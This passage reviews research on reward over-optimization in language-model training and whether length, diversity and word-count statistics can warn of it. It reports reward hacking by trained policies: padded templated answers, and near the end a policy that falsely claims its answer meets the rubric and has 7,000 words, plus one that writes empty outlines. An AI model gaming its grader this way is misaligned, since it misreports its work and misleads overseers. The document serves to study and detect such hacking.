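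The gold model's labels were also consistent, unlike those people give. The proxies learned from these labels, so any mistake in the gold model counted as correct at every stage. The formulas describe how a proxy diverges from the gold model, which may not be how it diverges from human judgment.

### A KL budget from the number of comparisons

In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gave a formula connecting the peak to the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not done. It used a simplified model in which each possible response's gold reward is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

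The argument compares two limits. A policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random responses, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log m). The data impose a similar limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to any new prompt. Even perfect use of the comparisons can't beat picking the best of about 2pM responses. Together these give

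gain in gold score ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Moving further from the starting policy stops helping once K is around log(pM). The paper therefore recommends a KL budget that grows with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimization. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 nats to the budget.

The experiments testing the theory used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly as √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%). The fit was slightly worse with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking.

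These results concern the height of the peak. The theory is much less settled as a rule for when to stop a run. Nobody knows p, the fraction of responses that are relevant, for a real dataset, and its value makes a large difference. With 65,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 11 if every response is relevant and 6.5 if only 1% are. The experiments also used best-of-n and exponential reweighting, with no policy training or human labels, and best-of-n went only to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats.

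Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently than that. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons, and their final policies, at 14 and 18 nats, exceeded even the most generous reading of the budget. Labelers still preferred the policies' summaries to the human-written ones. The rule is more useful for adjusting an existing budget when the dataset grows than for setting the first one.

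### The same shape with rubric rewards

By 2026 many developers were training on rubrics, written lists of weighted criteria. A judge model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models this way on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps they tested the policy on separate benchmarks and had both the training judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same responses. People wrote the rubrics for the medical benchmark but didn't grade the answers.

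On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score kept climbing, to 72%. The gold score fell much further on science questions, where it peaked at about 67% near step 200 and had lost 21.5 points by step 600.

Yang and colleagues point out that a gold judge with a fixed bias would shift the whole curve up or down without bending it. A bias that depends on style could bend the curve, because Claude's grades would fall if it penalized the format that the policy was drifting toward. Only human grading could rule this out. The late responses are some evidence against this explanation, since they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists with little content.

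To slow the decline, the researchers removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. They scored all responses to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so the rewards stayed comparable, and they always used the full rubric for evaluations. A template that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", then earns its reward only some of the time. Removing criteria leaves the average training signal the same apart from its scale, but it adds noise, especially for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established why the method works.

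Dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The model still over-optimized, but its science score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout. Dropping about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%. This change added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the gold score across the two domains and three model sizes.

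POW3R takes the opposite approach and gives more weight to the criteria on which a policy's responses differ most, because those seem the most informative. On medical questions it averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the unmodified run, and it scored lower at every checkpoint in the comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria on which responses differ are often the ones the policy is currently learning to game. They ran a simplified version of POW3R only once, so the size of the deficit is uncertain. Nearly all of their other results also come from single runs.

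They also measured entropy, which is low when the policy is nearly certain of each next token. Entropy is related to the diversity statistics, but computing it requires the model's probabilities as well as its text. On science questions, average entropy was 0.295 in the unmodified run, 0.347 with dropout and 0.356 with block dropout. The medical runs had the same order with smaller gaps.

The runs that kept more of their quality also kept more variety. But these averages cover steps 300 to 600, after the gold score had peaked, so they can't be used to tell whether entropy dropped before, during or after the decline. Entropy was also noisy at single steps, so an alarm would have to smooth it over several steps, which would shorten any lead time.

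### KL as the baseline to beat

A run with a KL penalty already computes the KL divergence, so developers can monitor it without extra computation. They can stop at a KL value that worked in an earlier run, which is reasonable when conditions are similar because the gold score changes little near its peak. A behavioral statistic is worth monitoring only if it does better than this. A fair test would choose both the KL limit and the statistic's alarm level on one set of runs, then use each to stop a new set and compare the gold scores at those stopping points.

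KL measures how much the policy has changed, regardless of what changed. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. Conversely, a harmful change may add little KL. Suppose a fifth of the starting policy's answers flatter the user. A policy that always flatters but is otherwise the same has a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.6 nats, far below the 14 and 18 nats of the good summarization policies. A count of flattering answers would easily catch this change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also notes that KL can miss a shift to a sycophantic tone, and reports that over-optimization is common even under strict KL limits, including in methods such as DPO that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

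Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the problem theoretically in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They showed that when reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, some policies can get an arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, for which a weaker KL penalty can bring real gains, so the problem is more a risk for future rewards than a description of current ones.

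Using an indicator to decide when to stop training has worked better than a KL penalty in at least one trial. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector that examines a reward model's internal representations. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model whose training was stopped using this detector won more comparisons, judged by GPT-4, than a policy trained with a KL penalty. The result is encouraging for early stopping in general, but the detector is not a text statistic, and the trial compared it with a penalty rather than a well-chosen KL limit.

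The timing also varies with the flaw in the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers gave the training judge one of several biases. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which the gap between the biased and unbiased rewards and the frequency of the rewarded trick had both passed set thresholds. Policies tended to exploit biases toward a certain tone or certain words early, and a bias toward self-praise later. A step count or KL limit that suits one flaw can be wrong for another, and a developer usually doesn't know which flaw the reward has.

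The published curves rarely include behavioral statistics, so they leave open whether such statistics do better. Stiennon and colleagues analyzed length and copying in their finished policies, not along the over-optimization curve. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that optimized policies in other experiments wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better, but their curves track only reward and KL. In the science runs of Yang and colleagues, every response from the unmodified policy late in training reached the length limit. Truncation may have caused part of the fall in the gold score, since a truncated answer can lose its conclusion. The share of responses at the limit is easy to record, and plotting it alongside the gold score every 20 steps would have shown which changed first.

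## Controlled experiments on output length

Training code records mean length at every step, but few experiments have published it next to a gold score for the same checkpoints. Most experiments compare the start of a run with its end, which can show how often a length alarm would have been wrong but rarely how much advance warning it would have given. All of the experiments below used models or answer keys for grading, so none shows how human readers would have rated the longer or shorter answers.

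### How much of the reward gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, the usual starting point, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, compared by people; Stack has answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes; and RLCD has dialogues with automatically generated preferences. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and used PPO to optimize a policy against it.

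The preference data only slightly favored longer answers. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. The reward models favored length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. As the reweighting formula would predict, mean answer length rose during training, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

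To find out how a slight preference for longer answers in the data became a strong one in the reward model, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, which means the model had learned little from them. Its few confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, even when they were wrong. The reward models may have relied too much on a small set of easy examples in which the longer answer was the preferred one.

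The researchers then measured how much of the reward gain came from length. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 and the gain within bins was 0.02, or about 2% of the total. The gain within bins was 27% of the total on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from the trained policy were short enough to share a bin with the earlier ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share within bins was still only 15%.

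All this could describe a policy that was getting worse, but the judge said otherwise. *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated annotators preferred the trained WebGPT policy to the starting policy 58% of the time. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers nothing except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length-only reward is highest at a target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, and falls as outputs get shorter or longer than L. On WebGPT, the policy trained on this reward won 56% of its comparisons with the starting policy, almost as many as the policy trained on a learned reward. It won 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for standard training.

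These results don't show that the judge simply liked long answers. The length-only WebGPT policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the standard policy's 230, yet the two policies did about equally well. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest, the mean was 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%, lower than for either of the other two. Mean length was therefore a poor guide to this judge's preferences. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the length-only policy had to reach the target by writing more descriptive answers.

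Attempts to stop outputs from growing longer had mixed results. On WebGPT, a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards and the exclusion of long outputs from training each reduced mean length to between 120 and 128 tokens, and the resulting policies won 45% to 49% of their comparisons with the standard policy. Balancing the preference data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage worked better on Stack. The policy trained this way averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting policy's 203, and won 57% of its comparisons with the standard policy. On RLCD, the policy trained on balanced data won 44%, and on WebGPT, balancing produced a reward model that was barely better than chance.

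The study can't show whether length gives early warning, because it compares endpoints and the standard policies never fell below their starting quality. It does show how length could raise a false alarm, since length more than doubled on WebGPT while judged quality went up.

### A frozen reward and a refitted one

A recent experiment includes a run that did get worse and a closely matched control. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a small classifier to distinguish GPT-5.1's demonstrations from a policy's own responses. The classifier used eight features of each response: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a judge model, five topic proportions, and length. The reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the response was a demonstration.

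The researchers froze the classifier after its first fit in one run and kept refitting it to the policy's recent responses in the other. Both runs started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, and lasted 1,250 steps.

Under the frozen reward, mean response length rose from 574 tokens over the first 50 steps to 1,480 over the last 50, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier had learned at the outset that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations, and nothing corrected it when the policy's responses exceeded the demonstrations' length. With refitting, mean length rose from 553 to 648 tokens. Once the policy's responses became longer than the demonstrations, the classifier learned to associate extra length with the policy, which removed the incentive to write still longer responses.

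Gemini 2.5 Flash compared responses from each model with those of the original Qwen model. The fine-tuned model won 79.0% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning, 58.1% after reinforcement learning with the frozen reward, and 85.8% after reinforcement learning with the refitted one. Training on the frozen reward therefore seems to have made the policy worse. In a direct comparison, the refitted run's policy beat the frozen run's 84.2% of the time.

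Two further comparisons suggest that length was the flaw. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen and refitted rewards produced similar win rates, 83.7% and 84.6%. When they kept length but started from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, the frozen reward caused no large drift in length, and the judge had no clear preference between the frozen and refitted runs.

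Length changed a lot in the run that deteriorated and stayed fairly close to the demonstrations in the controls. That is encouraging for specificity, but the researchers had made length an explicit input to the reward, so exploitation was likely to affect it. A reward model that overvalued flattery would be a harder test. The experiment also doesn't show whether length rose before quality fell, because the judge graded only the final policies. Length was recorded throughout the run, so grading a few intermediate checkpoints would show which happened first.

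The frozen classifier's scores were a second warning sign. By the end of training, the classifier scored the policy's responses above the demonstrations about 92% of the time on held-out prompts. A proxy that ranks a small model far above the experts it imitates has probably stopped measuring quality. This check also takes little compute, but it requires the demonstrations and the reward in addition to the policy's text.

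### Longer answers under rubric rewards

Longer answers can also earn more reward when nobody has made length a feature. Most rubric criteria reward an answer for containing something, and a longer answer has more room to contain it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of facts, disclaimers or formatting, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. When they followed the same prompts through training, length correlated with the presence criteria at 0.53 and essentially not at all with the others.

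Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science questions, using either a weak training judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). In the medical run with the strong judge, responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three frontier models then compared the final policy with the original model. They preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

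So whether length gave a useful warning depends on which of these verdicts is used as the gold score. The next table covers all four main runs.

| Run | Growth in length | Rubric score from the three judges | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak training judge | 4.1 times | Peaked mid-run | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong training judge | 2.8 times | Peaked near the end | −0.95 |
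| Science, weak training judge | 2.4 times | Peaked mid-run | −1.65 |
| Science, strong training judge | 1.6 times | Peaked near the end | −0.31 |

Within each subject, length grew more in the run that went wrong sooner, but no single length limit separates the runs with a weak judge from those with a strong judge. An alarm at twice the starting length would catch both weak-judge runs but also go off in the medical run with the strong judge. An alarm at three times the starting length would miss the science run with the weak judge. If the verdicts without the rubric are right, all four policies got worse, so none of these alarms would have been false.

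Length and a quality score are available at the same checkpoints for the strong medical run. Mahmoud and colleagues tested that run on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and used a model to do the grading.

| Step | HealthBench score | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.212 | 2,067 |
| 75 | 0.252 | 2,692 |
| 175 | 0.278 | 3,037 |
| 225 | 0.293 | 3,126 |
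| 275 | 0.300 | 3,254 |
| 375 | 0.314 | 3,400 |
| 425 | 0.313 | 3,470 |
| Last | 0.308 | 3,444 |

About two-thirds of the growth in length had happened by step 175, well before the score peaked at step 375. An alarm set at 1.5 times the starting length would have gone off at step 225, 150 steps before the peak. But a developer who stopped there would have given up about a fifth of the improvement in score to avoid a final drop of 0.006, which may be noise.

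The judges who worked without the rubric viewed the same run less favorably, rating the final policy's HealthBench answers 0.24 points below the original model's. Stopping early may therefore have been the better choice. The paper tracks these judges' ratings through training but doesn't test whether length changed before they turned negative.

The medical run with the weak judge declined more clearly. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. An early warning would have been most useful in this run, but the paper gives only the total growth in length, so it is unknown whether that growth came before the decline in score.

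More text also creates more opportunities for error. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the factual claims in responses and found that, among responses to the same prompt, those that satisfied more of the presence criteria contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims had almost no relationship with the criteria. A reader may still be worse off with a long answer with three errors than a short one with one, even if the error rate is the same.

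Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found even more uniform growth in length on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions. They trained Qwen3 models with cheap and expensive judges. Mean response length started at about 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial ones, and grew under every judge to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, between 35% and 96% of responses were cut off at the limit, depending on the run.

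The researchers wrote that they could not distinguish useful elaboration from verbosity or exploitation of the reward. Their main results may not settle the question either. Three reference judges scored many of the trained policies above the untrained model, but they used the same kind of rubric that had rewarded the growth in length. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges can reverse their verdict when the rubric is removed. The PRBench scores also come from one fixed point late in training, so they cannot be used to measure lead time.

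### When answers shrink

Optimization can also make answers much shorter. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts broke the company's rules. The models were supposed to reason through the relevant policy before giving a verdict, but the reward checked only whether the verdict matched the correct label. Over training, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some explanations had no real content.

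The reward came from known labels, not a reward model, so this isn't strictly over-optimization of a learned reward. The flaw is similar, though, because the developers wanted sound reasoning and a correct verdict but rewarded only the verdict. A learned reward that ignores explanations could have the same effect.

As the outputs got shorter, the measured rate of factual errors fell. Liu and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the loss of text, since a model that makes fewer statements has fewer chances to make a mistake. A developer who used that error rate as the gold score would have thought the run was going well. An alarm on output length might have been more informative than the error rate, because it would have shown that the error rate no longer covered the same amount of reasoning.

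The paper does not establish whether the collapse came before a fall in quality. The verdicts plateaued quite early rather than declining, and the factual measure improved for the wrong reason. What counts as a fall in quality also depends on the system's purpose. The missing explanation would matter to someone handling an appeal, but perhaps not to a moderator who needs only the label.

Length collapsed more severely when Plesner and colleagues trained their smallest model on HealthBench with LFM2 24B, a judge whose ratings barely agreed with the reference judges'. Mean length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. At step 99 the policy scored 0.03 on a mixed set of questions, compared with 0.29 for the untrained model. An alarm for short answers would certainly have caught this, but it may not have given much early warning, since a policy that writes one token has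 already stopped answering. The published scores don't include the steps during which length collapsed.

The same study had failures that a length alarm would probably have missed. With Qwen3 8B as the training judge, policies of all three sizes scored lower after training than before. The largest fell from 0.33 to 0.11 on the mixed questions. Length grew little or slowly in these runs, and the researchers could not find the cause. The training judge agreed with the reference judges on about three-quarters of the criteria, so checking it before training would not have raised much concern either.

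### Length changes in runs that improve

Some models become better and more concise at the same time. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The reward depended mainly on whether the answer was correct, with a small bonus for the right format. They counted a prediction as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

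One model's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 71.4% while its written reasoning became steadily shorter. Another model, trained from the same start with a different algorithm, also reached 71.4% but kept coherent reasoning. On an independent test set, the model with the shrinking reasoning scored 67.5% and the other scored 61.8%. The loss of length did not harm accuracy, so an alarm based on it would have been false.

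The explanations got worse. The model often justified its choice by writing that one idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. In an earlier run that started without examples of reasoning, the policy stopped writing reasoning partway through but still received the format bonus. Mule and colleagues added a penalty for responses under 600 characters, and the policy met the minimum by repeating three or four sentences.

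Length can also increase in a healthy run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in January 2025 and trained on problems with checkable answers, went from writing hundreds of reasoning tokens to thousands as its math scores rose. The model used the extra tokens to work through harder problems. An alarm based on its original output length would have given a false warning early in training.

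Output length may also change in much the same way whether the reward is accurate or noisy. On the PRBench finance questions, Gemma 4 31B agreed with the reference judges on 91% of criteria and GPT-OSS-20B on 86%. Policies trained with these two judges both drifted toward the length limit and finished with scores of 0.46 and 0.45. A policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 90% of criteria, drifted the same way but scored only 0.38, so the length curves alone would not have identified it as the weaker run.

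Some of the growth may have come from the training algorithm rather than the judges. Plesner and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Its standard form has a known length bias, which Mule and colleagues tried to avoid with modified versions. A developer who changes the algorithm may therefore need a new alarm level even if the reward stays the same.

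### Setting a length alarm

These experiments support an alarm that detects both increases and decreases in output length. As a rough trial, suppose it goes off when mean length falls below half its starting value or rises above 1.5 times that value. The table applies this rule to eight of the runs, using each study's own graders.

| Run | Final length, relative to the start | Alarm | Final quality, relative to the start |
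|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward (Wiliński and colleagues) | 2.6 times | Yes | Worse |
| Refitted reward (Wiliński and colleagues) | 1.2 times | No | Better |
| WebGPT (Singhal and colleagues) | 2.3 times | Yes | Better |
| Stack (Singhal and colleagues) | 1.3 times | No | Better |
| Medical, weak judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 4.1 times | Yes | Better with a rubric but past its peak, worse without one |
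| Medical, strong judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 2.8 times | Yes | Better with a rubric, worse without one |
| Smallest model, LFM2 judge (Plesner and colleagues) | Almost zero | Yes | Worse |
| Largest model, Qwen3 8B judge (Plesner and colleagues) | Little growth | Probably not | Worse |

The rule detects two clear failures, raises no alarm in two good runs, gives one false alarm and probably misses one failure. The medical runs count as successes or false alarms depending on the judge. This test favors the rule because the limits were chosen after the results were known and the runs are a small convenience sample. Even so, an alarm triggered only by growth in length would have missed the collapse to one token and the shrinking explanations at Meta.

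For a model that starts out too terse, the length of answers already known to be good, such as the 532-token average of the GPT-5.1 demonstrations, is a better reference than the model's own starting length. The developer should also measure reasoning separately from the final answer, since a model can stop giving its reasoning without changing the length of that answer.

Near the length limit, the share of truncated responses is more informative than the mean length. On PRBench, the mean could have risen by only about another 2%, while the truncated share still varied from 35% to 96% between runs. The finance run with GPT-OSS-120B had the highest share, up from 9% at the start, and one of the lower scores. One run can't establish a pattern, and cutting off the answers may itself have lowered the score. If it did, the alarm would still have alerted the developer to a problem that could be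 fixed by raising the limit, whether or not the policy was exploiting its reward.

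## Controlled experiments on lexical diversity, hedging and refusals

A token count shows that answers have grown, but not which words were added. Diversity measures and counts of specific words depend on the wording, so they might detect reward hacking that leaves length unchanged. But most experiments have measured them only at the end of training, and often in models that had improved.

### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

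Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to the same question. Distinct-n measures how much their wording varies, and embedding-based variety measures how much their meaning varies. To calculate the second, a small model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and the developer averages the distance between pairs of answers. If a policy tells one story in 16 different wordings, distinct-n will be high and embedding-based variety will be low. The repetition rate is meant to detect loops inside one answer, which neither of these measures is designed to do. Token entropy is calculated from the policy's probabilities instead of its text.

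Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, using comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Within each set of 16, length-adjusted distinct-n and embedding-based variety were both much lower after RLHF than in the fine-tuned model that RLHF started from. A third measure, which checks whether outputs contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. Despite the sharp drop in variety on the first two measures, GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the RLHF summaries higher.

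The researchers also took one summary per post and measured variety across posts. This variety fell only slightly, but the drop may be the more useful warning sign, because a policy that uses one template for every question gives similar answers to different questions. Best-of-16 selection with a reward model did not reduce variety across posts on either measure, so reinforcement learning itself probably contributed to the drop.

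In this experiment, a stronger KL penalty lowered quality and further reduced variety among answers to the same prompt, even though it should have preserved variety by holding the policy close to a more varied starting model. Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference between the models. Kirk and colleagues suspected that the measures were at fault, since they suit outputs of about a sentence, and noted that the longer answers of RLHF models can distort them.

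Later work suggests that much of the narrowing can happen before reinforcement learning begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage of training. The table gives the change in embedding-based variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. The Think models learned from the written reasoning of two other models, and the Instruct models from a broader mix of data.

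| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The reinforcement learning stage for Think and Instruct used checkable rewards, so the table doesn't describe over-optimization of a learned reward. It shows how much an alarm for falling variety would depend on the starting point. The Think model had about a third of its variety left when reinforcement learning began and then regained a little, so the alarm would have had little to detect.

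Distinct-n and the embedding measure can also move in opposite directions. On story-writing prompts, the Think model's adjusted distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding-based variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its wording became more varied but its stories became more alike, so a developer tracking only distinct-n would have missed the narrowing. GPT-4.1 mini preferred those stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a warning based on embeddings would have been a false alarm, at least by that model's standard.

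### Why variety falls in good runs

Removing mistakes lowers the variety of a model's answers, even if the good answers stay as varied as before. Suppose a model gets a math question right 56% of the time and otherwise gives one of four wrong answers with equal probability. Two of its answers will differ 64% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 93%, two answers will differ only 13% of the time.

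Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring variety among all answers and then among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained among correct answers. About 60% remained on math, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about format. The same drop can therefore have different causes on different prompts, and telling them apart requires an answer key or a judge.

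A judge that grades one answer at a time can't detect the remaining narrowing, because each of 16 nearly identical good stories gets a good grade. The narrowing still reduces the benefit of sampling several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers to grade-school math problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, but the Think model's by only 0.4. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, this lowered accuracy for every model, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

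Better answers don't have to be less varied. In *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026), ordinary RLHF reduced variety in most settings, but a method that maximizes entropy subject to a constraint on quality beat it on both variety and quality in every setting. For developers who use such a method, a sudden loss of variety may be a more informative warning of over-optimization, because their healthy runs should lose less variety.

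Token entropy also falls in healthy training. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a continuous decline during RLHF, with no obvious point at which to raise an alarm. Entropy can fall without reinforcement learning, too. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), more supervised fine-tuning lowered entropy from 0.281 to 0.024 while accuracy on math problems rose from 9.7% to 15.8%. Entropy also can't replace a direct measure of the variety of finished answers, because *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

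Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed entropy in *OPD Before RL*. They fine-tuned two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a teacher model's answers, sampling the answers more randomly for one version. That version had higher entropy, but after 200 steps of reinforcement learning the two had almost the same reward, 0.709 and 0.711. Entropy by itself made little difference to early progress. In *Rubric Dropout*, the runs with higher entropy kept more of their quality, but something else may have caused both.

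None of these studies shows whether variety falls before a gold score does. Kirk and colleagues compared finished models, and Karouzos and colleagues compared the stages of training. Wang and colleagues plotted entropy next to a score throughout training, but the score came from the same judge that supplied the reward.

### Overused words

Chat models use certain words, such as "delve", far more often than people do. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether human preferences could be the cause. They compared a small Llama 3.2 model before and after instruction and preference training by having both versions continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The trained version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, and the base version about 4 times. The trained version also used "nuanced" about 84 times as often, but that ratio is based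 on roughly one use by the base version. The trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the human originals.

Juzek and Ward then imitated the labeling process. They generated many versions of the same abstracts, discarded those with notorious words such as "delve", and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract contained many more of the overused words. They recruited participants in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire labelers there. In 4,039 ratings, participants preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, a statistically significant but very slight preference.

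A 52.4% preference seems too small to explain the change in the model, since it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 in the Bradley-Terry model. Even if one word accounted for the whole gap, exponential reweighting at t = 10 would make answers with that word only about 2.6 times as common relative to answers without it. The 29-fold increase in "underscore" would need a t of about 35. Training may have exaggerated the preference, as the reward models of Singhal and colleagues did with length. The two Llama versions also differ in other ways, including instruction tuning and safety training, although Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause.

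A count of such words is hard to use as a warning because the participants acting as labelers slightly favored them. The count could rise along with their ratings while regular users grow more irritated, so whether the rise indicates over-optimization depends on whose judgment serves as the gold score. Juzek and Ward did not track a policy through training, so their results don't show whether the words become common before or after any change in quality.

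### Answers that claim to meet the criteria

Word counts are more promising when the words themselves raise the reward. Wang and colleagues found such a case when they trained models on science questions, with Qwen3-32B checking each response against a rubric. One policy increasingly wrote that its answers were complete and correct while leaving out the required content. When asked to derive a probability distribution in physics, it described the order of the derivation, claimed that it had written at least 7,000 words and that the response met the rubric criteria, and received full marks from the judge.

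To measure how common this was, the researchers searched for phrases that mentioned the rubric or praised the response's own correctness, structure or length. At step 600, the search flagged 75.2% of the policy's responses. It flagged only 1.7% of responses from a second policy, which had the same kind of reinforcement learning but was prepared differently. The first policy had begun by imitating complete answers from a teacher model that could see the rubric, while the second had learned by distillation, writing its own answers and matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

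Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, instructing it to ignore bare claims and quote the text that satisfied each criterion. They removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. The first policy's mean score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since unflagged responses kept their original scores, the flagged ones lost an average of about 0.57 each. The original reward also no longer distinguished between responses to 41.2% of the prompts, because all eight sampled responses had full marks. On those prompts, the rubric provided no training signal for preferring one response over another.

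The second policy's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because so few responses were flagged that regrading could hardly have lowered the score, whatever was in the other 98.3%. GPT-4o mini provides better evidence because it graded every response on a separate set of test questions, using similar rules. Distillation scored higher there too, but by much less, with 0.829 against 0.815 for the 7-billion-parameter models.

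In another run, Wang and colleagues dropped the instruction telling the teacher to maximize the rubric score, and the policy learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "discuss the performance implications" and provide an example, and the judge again gave full marks. A search for claims of correctness would probably miss many such answers, so they wrote another rule, which flags responses with at least five bullet points that begin with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896 the rule flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag good step-by-step advice.

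A developer who doesn't already know the trick could compare word frequencies at the current checkpoint with those at the start, much as Juzek and Ward compared their two Llama models. Phrases such as "meets the rubric criteria" should stand out quickly, because they are rarely needed in science answers. The comparison would also turn up many harmless changes, and somebody would have to read examples to tell these from signs of the trick.

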